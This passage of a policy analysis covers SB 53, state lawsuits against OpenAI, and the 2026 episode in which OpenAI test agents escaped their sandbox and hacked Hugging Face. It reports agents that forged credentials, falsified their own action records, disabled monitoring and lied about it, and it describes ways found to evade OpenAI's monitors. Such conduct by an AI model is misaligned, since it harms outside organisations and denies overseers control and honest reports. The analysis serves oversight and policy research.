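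That inference is plausible but unproven. Part of the jump in the score may also come from the mode itself, which gives a model more opportunity to reason than the standard version does. Still, the promise Gallagher quoted depends on how much performance improves, whether or not the underlying model is new, and a rise of more than 50 percentage points is hard to call immaterial. Google may have kept its promise to run additional evaluations and failed only to show the results, but outsiders could not tell. The model card that appeared a week later is weak evidence that the questions had any effect, because Google probably planned to publish it with the new model anyway.

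The dispute over xAI concerned a numerical limit, which should have left less room for interpretation. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that coding models often carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, which makes dishonesty more dangerous.

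xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. This could be a sign that a precise promise influenced how the company trained a model. It could equally mean that xAI chose the version or the test conditions that produced a passing score, or that the result was luck. SB 53 was not yet in force when Grok Code Fast 1 came out, so the state could not have fined xAI for it.

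OpenAI, Google and xAI all defended themselves by saying that their commitments did not apply to the models in question. No one was responsible for deciding this before release, and a court would have taken months or years. A company that can decide what its own commitment means loses little by making one, even if the law requires the company to honor it.

### Enforcement under SB 53

The California attorney general does not appear to have brought any public action under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The office refused to comment in February, so confidential inquiries remain possible. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office said it was formally investigating the Hugging Face incident and monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, but it did not single out SB 53.

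Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

A developer can still break its own framework without causing an incident that the law covers, so the state could in principle have acted on such a breach alone. But it would first have had to establish which document was binding. In her February article, Nolan treated the Preparedness Framework as enforceable under SB 53, but in her July article she described it as voluntary. Between the two articles, OpenAI had named its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that met the law's requirements. To penalise OpenAI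 for breaking a framework promise in July, the state would probably have had to rely on that newer text, which left the company more discretion.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's non-profit and for-profit arms, under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws let the state challenge misleading statements wherever a company made them, and dangerous conduct whether or not the company had made any promise, so they apply regardless of which document OpenAI had designated under SB 53.

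The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money by believing the company.

To support a deception claim over a published statement, the state has to show that the statement differed from the facts in a way that would mislead an ordinary reader. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when training and experimenting with models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face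 only when Hugging Face reported it. If a company says it watches its experiments constantly but learns of a cyberattack from the victim days later, the state has a fairly simple argument that the statement would mislead an ordinary reader.

California's case against OpenAI appears to rely partly on the text of the company's Preparedness Framework. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says the state alleges that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework called for. This fits the attorney general's broader allegation that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies.

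The state is not suing OpenAI for breaking SB 53, though the attorney general may discuss the law as background. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists the legal claims as public nuisance, deceptive acts and unfair acts. The state could have argued that breaking SB 53 was an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but according to the summary it based that argument on nuisance law instead.

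If the allegation about the Preparedness Framework succeeds, it will matter for every developer that has both a modest compliance framework and a more ambitious voluntary policy. SB 53 may apply only to the compliance framework, but the law against deception can apply to the voluntary policy as well. A developer that fully followed its compliance framework could then still be liable for misleading the public about its best practices.

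Deception does not explain all the harm, because the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on anyone there believing OpenAI's safety policy. The nuisance claim instead treats the owners of the attacked systems, and the public at large, as the victims. According to Vinyas, the state argues that OpenAI's agents obstructed the free use of property and that the company's unsafe practices endanger anyone in California with a device connected to the internet. The California Attorney General's office says in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

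The state alleges that it was unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk. This unfairness claim does not depend on a promise either, and it relies on something close to the duty of care that California's legislature left out of SB 53's binding provisions.

### What the state wants, and how OpenAI responded

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the unfair practices and "abate" the nuisance by fixing its cause. It also seeks legal fees, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from it, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

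The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 episodes as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation per defendant for each of a million people who had seen a misleading statement, the penalty would be $5 billion. A court is unlikely to impose that much, but the possibility gives OpenAI a reason to settle.

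An order to fix the nuisance is the part of the case most likely to change safety methods. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to monitor every test run or have outsiders check its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it tests models. Vinyas notes that the state has given little detail about what it wants OpenAI to do. Another forum user doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies before trial.

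OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

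Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is common. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain the models through written instructions. But sharing a weakness with other developers is not a defence to a deception claim if OpenAI told the public that its own monitoring was better than it was.

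Some of the steps Pusateri listed would count as changes of method, but OpenAI took them before the state filed its lawsuit, so the lawsuit did not cause them. OpenAI also paused training before the lawsuit. Headwaters Wire, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI announced on 25 September that it would stop training its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October. The state served its subpoena on 30 September, after the announcement. The attack is the most likely explanation for these steps, although the prospect of legal action may have added pressure.

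The state also uses OpenAI's later disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's statement that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings gives plaintiffs evidence. Executives could draw the same lesson from the companies that admitted weak financial controls.

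The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of withholding information by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. These accusations are untested and conflict with Pusateri's account of constructive engagement. If a court accepts them, withholding information will have worsened OpenAI's position instead of protecting it.

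### Other suits over companies' statements

Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman in June under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's office accused them of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

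Eight more states sued separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They used the same lawyers and much of the same text. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Their evidence includes OpenAI's minimum age for its app and its pledge, which they say it did not fulfil, to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

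Most of the harms in these cases, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide, fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could respond by improving its protections for children without changing its tests for biological weapons. But the states also cite OpenAI's admissions about agents that escaped its control, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. According to Vinyas, some states want orders that would directly affect safety methods, including orders to stop evaluating or developing new models until third parties have verified the safeguards.

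Texas has sued OpenAI too, according to Vinyas. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a coalition of state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

In mid-October, four people who say that OpenAI's products harmed them also filed lawsuits in San Francisco. The legal group handling their cases had already filed a dozen complaints. A proposed class action over children's data began the same week.

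Four non-profits filed a suit in November that relies on companies' warnings rather than their promises. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs quote warnings about AI from the chief executives of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX and from a Google DeepMind paper. They also cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs write that "Defendants are not wrong", and argue that companies which know they cannot control their systems should have to stop.

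Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general. If the non-profits succeed anyway, developers will have a reason to talk less about catastrophic risk. They could not stop entirely, because SB 53 requires them to summarise their risk assessments, and a company that sells shares to the public has to describe serious risks to investors.

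### The privacy-policy precedent

American regulators have enforced companies' voluntary promises before. In the late 1990s, no general federal law required websites to have privacy policies, but many companies published them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, began treating broken privacy promises as a deceptive practice.

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog examined the Federal Trade Commission's privacy cases in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). Nearly all the cases had ended in settlements, so courts had said little about the law, but lawyers studied the settlements and advised their clients to follow them, much as they would court rulings. Solove and Hartzog argued that the agency had gradually moved beyond the literal words of companies' privacy policies. It also considered what consumers would reasonably expect and developed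 general standards for matters such as data security.

An early case, like the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, began with a watchdog complaint. In 2001 a coalition of consumer organisations complained to the FTC about Passport, Microsoft's online login service. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had overstated the service's security, but did not rely on any known breach. The 2002 settlement placed enforceable requirements on Microsoft's methods as well as addressing the disputed wording. The company had to set up a comprehensive security programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years.

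The FTC could tell Microsoft what a reasonable security programme should contain because computer security was already an established profession. AI developers and regulators agree much less about how to contain a highly capable agent, so a court or agency would find it harder to write a similar order. The privacy standards also took more than a decade of cases to develop, and California's suit against OpenAI is less than a month old.

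Companies also learned to protect themselves by writing privacy policies that are hard to violate, such as those that reserve the right to share data with "partners" for "business purposes." The FTC's attention to consumers' expectations limited this tactic, but long, permissive policies remain common.

### Deterrence and the incentive to promise less

Suppose one developer promises to monitor every test run continuously and another promises to monitor "where appropriate". Both leave a run unmonitored over a weekend, and in each case an agent attacks another company. The first developer has made a plainly false statement, but the second can argue that monitoring had not seemed appropriate, so a deception claim against it would be much weaker.

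Unfairness and nuisance claims would apply to both developers, because they concern what happened, whatever each developer promised. How much litigation encourages vague commitments therefore depends on which of California's claims succeed. If the court accepts all of them, a developer with vague commitments will still be liable for the attack, and the safest course will be to prevent it. If only the deception claim survives, developers will have a stronger incentive to say less.

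Business customers may still insist on firm commitments, but their pressure will improve the safety of products more than the safety of internal experiments, which customers rarely ask about.

So far, complaints alone have had little recorded effect on developers' methods. OpenAI and Google responded to the Midas Project's work with explanations, but neither company has credited it with a new safeguard. xAI eventually dropped the limit that had embarrassed it.

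The lawsuits are a more serious threat because a judge could issue orders and settlements could set standards for the whole industry, as they did for privacy. But no court has ruled on whether a safety framework can support a deception claim. The clearest changes of practice in these disputes, OpenAI's stronger safeguards and its six-day pause, followed an actual attack. Litigation may help make such changes last, particularly if a court or settlement turns them into obligations that OpenAI cannot later edit.

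## Incident reporting and the 2026 agent break-ins

SB 53's incident reports are supposed to alert the state to dangerous failures that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A state official said the law did not require a report. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their safety methods anyway, so the case helps separate the effect of an incident from that of a reporting duty.

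### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events. New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena.

| Event | Harm required | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Limited financial harm |
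| A developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Uncertain |

Under this definition, if someone stole the weights of a developer's most capable model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with the state unless somebody got hurt. Only the deception category can cover an event before it does serious harm.

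### Whether the break-in counted as deception

An incident falls under the deception category only if it meets three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the way it does so must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena, writing soon after the attack, found it uncertain whether each condition was met.

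On deception, they noted that the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might have just used every available means of solving the task, and outsiders did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) partly answered that question on 26 August, reporting that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

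That evidence strengthens the case but does not settle it. The agents falsified records to fool the test's automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The state could reply that agents also forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's access controls, as OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report.

The evaluation condition is easier to meet. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a sealed environment, and Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that it was meant to provoke an attack on a real company. SB 53's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding this kind of test outright. Some of the agents' earlier misconduct, in May, also took place during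 training runs.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries fell far short of mass death or $1 billion of damage. They added that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, so greater hacking skill alone may not be enough to meet it.

There is also a reasonable argument that the attack did reveal a material increase in catastrophic risk. The statutory definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control". Having described the attack that way, OpenAI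 would find it awkward to argue that the risk had not materially increased.

The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence about falsified records, and his statement does not bind a court.

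Arnold and Llerena object that the test is circular. A developer often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or showed increased risk until someone investigates, yet reports are meant to produce that information.

ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. The weakened monitoring and false denial fit the statutory deception condition better than the July attack does, but the state would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

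### What became public, and how late

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.

OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. According to the company, the agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, an alert on 19 July led staff to investigate, and staff linked the agents to the attack the next day. No AI law required the admission, but OpenAI may have had little choice, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

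More detail followed over the next five weeks. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were putting heavy pressure on OpenAI to explain its side. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published the findings of its investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

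A report under SB 53 would have contained much less. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, told the hearing that OpenAI's promised post-mortem would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53 (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

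Voluntary disclosure had limits too. OpenAI restricted METR's inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies. It could also redact non-public information, though METR said the text noted any redaction important to the conclusions. METR also depended on an invitation, which an investigator with legal powers would not need. Its investigators stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their judgements during drafting and editing.

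OpenAI's account covers part of what METR could not examine. One of its teams noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

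Other incidents took longer to emerge. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, Mission Local reports. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, which the Australian government did not learn about until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister calling the incident "completely unacceptable", although he described its direct effects as minor.

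Anthropic had similar delays. The company reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July one of its models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

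The contrast suggests that compulsory reporting would add most when an organisation doesn't notice an intrusion or cannot trace it, because it then depends on the developer to come forward. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days and published what it knew, which made it hard for OpenAI to stay silent. KQED notes that developers that had disclosed nothing by July, including Google DeepMind and xAI, may still have had incidents.

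### What the developers changed

Both companies altered how they test and train models in the three months after the attack.

| Date | Developer | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Stopped the hacking test and restricted outside network access from the affected research environment | OpenAI, technical report |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible | OpenAI, technical report |
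| By 10 August | Anthropic | Reviewed 141,000 test logs, found three break-ins and halted its testing | CalMatters |
| By 26 August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | OpenAI, August post |
| By 26 August | OpenAI | Required monitoring of models' written reasoning when its most capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations | OpenAI, August post |
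| 9 October | Anthropic | Suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations | Anthropic's October report |

OpenAI also set a rule that staff should pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Other items in its plan, such as tools for shutting down tests across the company, were still in development in August, so they had not yet changed its methods.

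The wider monitoring is probably the most important change. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the test that led to the attack. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI used lessons from this incident to improve the monitor.

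METR provided an outside check in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers with deep access found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring OpenAI used as of 21 July. They also found that the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning when their testing began, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August account unless the two accounts describe different systems. In October, OpenAI said it now monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

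### What drove the changes

The incident itself is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI imposed the first of them on the day it linked its agents to the attack, and accepted that they came "at the cost of research velocity".

Anthropic's response is more revealing because its models had not attacked Hugging Face. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed its logs because of OpenAI's incident. It found that its models had entered real organisations' systems after someone mistakenly connected test environments to the internet. Publication of the incident changed a rival's conduct, as publication seems to have done among American factories that reported their emissions, but no AI law had required the disclosure.

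OpenAI also attributed its August changes to the abilities of Astra, the model it was preparing to release. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and that OpenAI paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were in place. The pause resembles what OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to do with models at the "critical" level, so a written commitment may have changed what the company did, although that commitment was voluntary.

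Outside reviewers probably had a smaller role. METR's August investigation did not cover remedies, and OpenAI announced its wider monitoring about two months before METR published its test of the system. The researchers may, however, have shared findings privately as they worked.

Litigation is harder to rule out as a cause. California did not sue until November, after every change in the table, but OpenAI's technical report describes outside lawyers as key partners in its response. The lawyers would have seen the risk of a lawsuit long before the state sued.

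The evidence that SB 53 caused these changes is the weakest. The law requires frameworks to cover incident response, so it may have influenced the response plan that OpenAI then strengthened, but neither company cited it as a reason for its changes. Developers tightened their monitoring in the second half of 2026 after an event that, under the state's interpretation, nobody had to report, so it would probably be a mistake to credit SB 53.

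### What the state has received

California has not published how many incident reports it has received, including on the Cal OES reporting page. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state could also have learned about the July attack from OpenAI's summaries of internal-use risk, which are confidential.

The office's first yearly report, due from January 2027, will cover only critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Hugging Face attack would not be included, on Snow's reading of the law. Zero incidents in the report could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers failed to report, or that the definition excluded what did happen. Readers would learn little about safety methods even from a higher number, because the office must anonymise the information, and with so few large developers almost any detail could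 identify the company.

Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must also publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports. This summary may be more informative than incident reports, because employees can report a danger before an incident occurs.

New York's 72-hour deadline would not have changed the outcome in July. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the shared definition would have left the same doubt about whether the attack counted. OpenAI also disclosed the connection publicly the day after making it, well within either state's deadline.

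A shorter deadline would matter more if the definition of a reportable incident were wider. Suppose developers had to report agents taking over internal software, which OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face. An official who read the report promptly could have asked OpenAI why it had resumed testing, but would probably have needed the company's cooperation to stop the tests.

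### The case for a high threshold

Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer submits. If developers had to report every failed test or escaped agent, a small office could struggle and might miss a serious case while reviewing minor ones. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The July attack alone produced more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable".

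A low reporting threshold could also discourage developers from looking for problems. Anthropic searched its logs voluntarily, and it might have been less thorough if each discovery had created a legal duty and evidence that a future plaintiff could use.

The likely number of reports is a weaker objection. METR had documented 44 agent incidents across major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If developers had reported all of them in a single year, Cal OES would have received fewer than one a week. A legal duty would reveal more incidents, but Arnold and Llerena argue that a wide range of incidents can justify a short report if the state reserves detailed reports for the most serious. They also suggest letting developers report less urgent incidents periodically and in aggregate, which would reduce the office's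 workload and the penalty for finding problems. California's government has since recommended expanding reporting after "dozens of recent incidents", according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

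## Which safety methods disclosure makes visible and rewards

OpenAI's most important change after the July attack was probably its wider monitoring of training and test runs. Customers can't judge from a published document how well that monitoring works, though they can compare two models' scores on a capability test in a minute. Disclosure may therefore favor methods that are easy to describe and compare, a tendency known as legibility bias.

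### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If working on one task makes it harder to work on the others, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect creative thinking, which the tests leave out. An employer who cares about all the tasks may do better to pay a fixed wage than to offer a bonus for the measured ones.

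Suppose an AI developer's safety team has 100 staff-weeks to divide between a capability test, whose results it can publish, and internal monitoring, which outsiders cannot see. Both have diminishing returns, so the developer values t weeks of testing and m weeks of monitoring at

a√t + b√m

Here a and b are the weights the developer gives to the two tasks. The developer does best when t ÷ m = (a ÷ b)². If a and b are both 1, the team spends 50 weeks on each task.

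Suppose a disclosure law doubles the value of the test to the developer, because customers and raters notice the results. With a = 2, the best ratio is 4 to 1, so the team spends 80 weeks on testing and 20 on monitoring. The developer has more to publish, but if the two tasks still contribute equally to safety, the total safety benefit, √t + √m, falls from 14.1 to 13.4.

This result depends on the budget staying fixed. If the extra attention leads the developer to expand the team to 125 staff-weeks, it will spend 100 on testing and 25 on monitoring. The safety benefit rises to 15, even though monitoring has half its original staff time. Any budget above about 111 weeks leaves the developer safer than before, but monitoring returns to its original 50 weeks only if the budget reaches 250.

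The two tasks may also complement each other. When a test reveals a new hacking skill, the monitoring team learns what to look for, which could make monitoring more valuable. Rewarding testing might then increase both kinds of work.

### How easily outsiders can check each method

Thresholds, benchmark tests and named outside evaluators are the easiest to check. Anyone can read a threshold, researchers can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, and a journalist can ask an evaluator whether it did the work.

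Other methods leave little for outsiders to examine. Good security engineering prevents thefts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and a detailed description of it could help an attacker. A research team that finds that a promising safeguard doesn't work has learned something useful but has no success to advertise. A company can publish the size of its safety staff, but outsiders can't confirm what those people do. A company that decides not to release a dangerous model doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it.

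The items that SB 53 requires developers to disclose range from easy to hard to check:

| SB 53 item | What outsiders can check | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a released model, such as its intended uses | The model itself and its terms of use | Easy |
| Capability thresholds | Their wording and precision | Easy |
| Use of third parties | A named evaluator's own account | Easy if the developer names the evaluator |
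| Framework updates and justifications | Differences between published versions | Easy but slow |
| Summaries of risk assessments and results | Scores on public tests | Easy for public tests, hard for private ones |
| Mitigations | Safeguards that users can try to defeat | Partly |
| Use of national and international standards | Whether the framework matches the standard | Partly |
| Other steps taken to follow the framework | Any steps that leave a public trace | Mostly hard |
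| Review before release or extensive internal use | The stated procedure | Hard |
| Internal governance | The stated procedure | Hard |
| Incident response | Little until an incident becomes public | Hard |
| Security of model weights | Little until a theft becomes public | Hard |
| Risk from internal use | The framework's description, but not the confidential summaries | Hard |
| Critical safety incidents | Anonymised yearly information, or a victim's account | Hard |

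SB 53 does not require developers to disclose staff numbers, failed research or models they decided not to release. The required disclosures that are hardest to check include several that matter most when a developer runs powerful agents on its own computers. Bommasani and colleagues had listed safety and security practices among the areas where the public lacked information, and wanted independent checks as well as publication.

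Even an item at the easy end of the scale can involve a difficult judgement. For example, outsiders can read a capability threshold but often can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

### Where inside reviewers disagreed with the published account

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under its voluntary policy, shows how much can depend on that judgement. The public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative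 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public statement may have been literally true, but it gave readers little idea of how close that judgment was.

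Readers also have to take much of METR's own analysis on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, and it means some evidence would stay hidden even if developers were better at describing it.

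A review of Anthropic's monitoring provides the most direct evidence about a method that outsiders can't see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's risk claims on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

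This review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions during its checks.

Reviewers with inside access do not always find a worse picture than the public one. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared another of the company's public cases with the unredacted text and found that the public version generally represented the evidence clearly. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redacted information mattered to the conclusions only where METR explicitly said so.

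Disclosed evidence can also be weak. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. A survey result is easy to publish and compare, but this one revealed little about the overall risk.

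These reviews show that outsiders can get too favourable an impression of hidden work, which is one condition for legibility bias. They don't show that Anthropic moved staff away from that work. Most of them also concern a single company that chose to let reviewers in, so they are weak evidence about developers that don't let outsiders review their work.

Anthropic has since given reviewers more access. In October it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team, Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. Anthropic also provided hardware and desks, and gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, though it kept the right to redact confidential information. This access makes hidden methods easier to check, but SB 53 does not require it.

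### Proposals for disclosing internal use

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models that developers use for sensitive work in-house. They would give priority to four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
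- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

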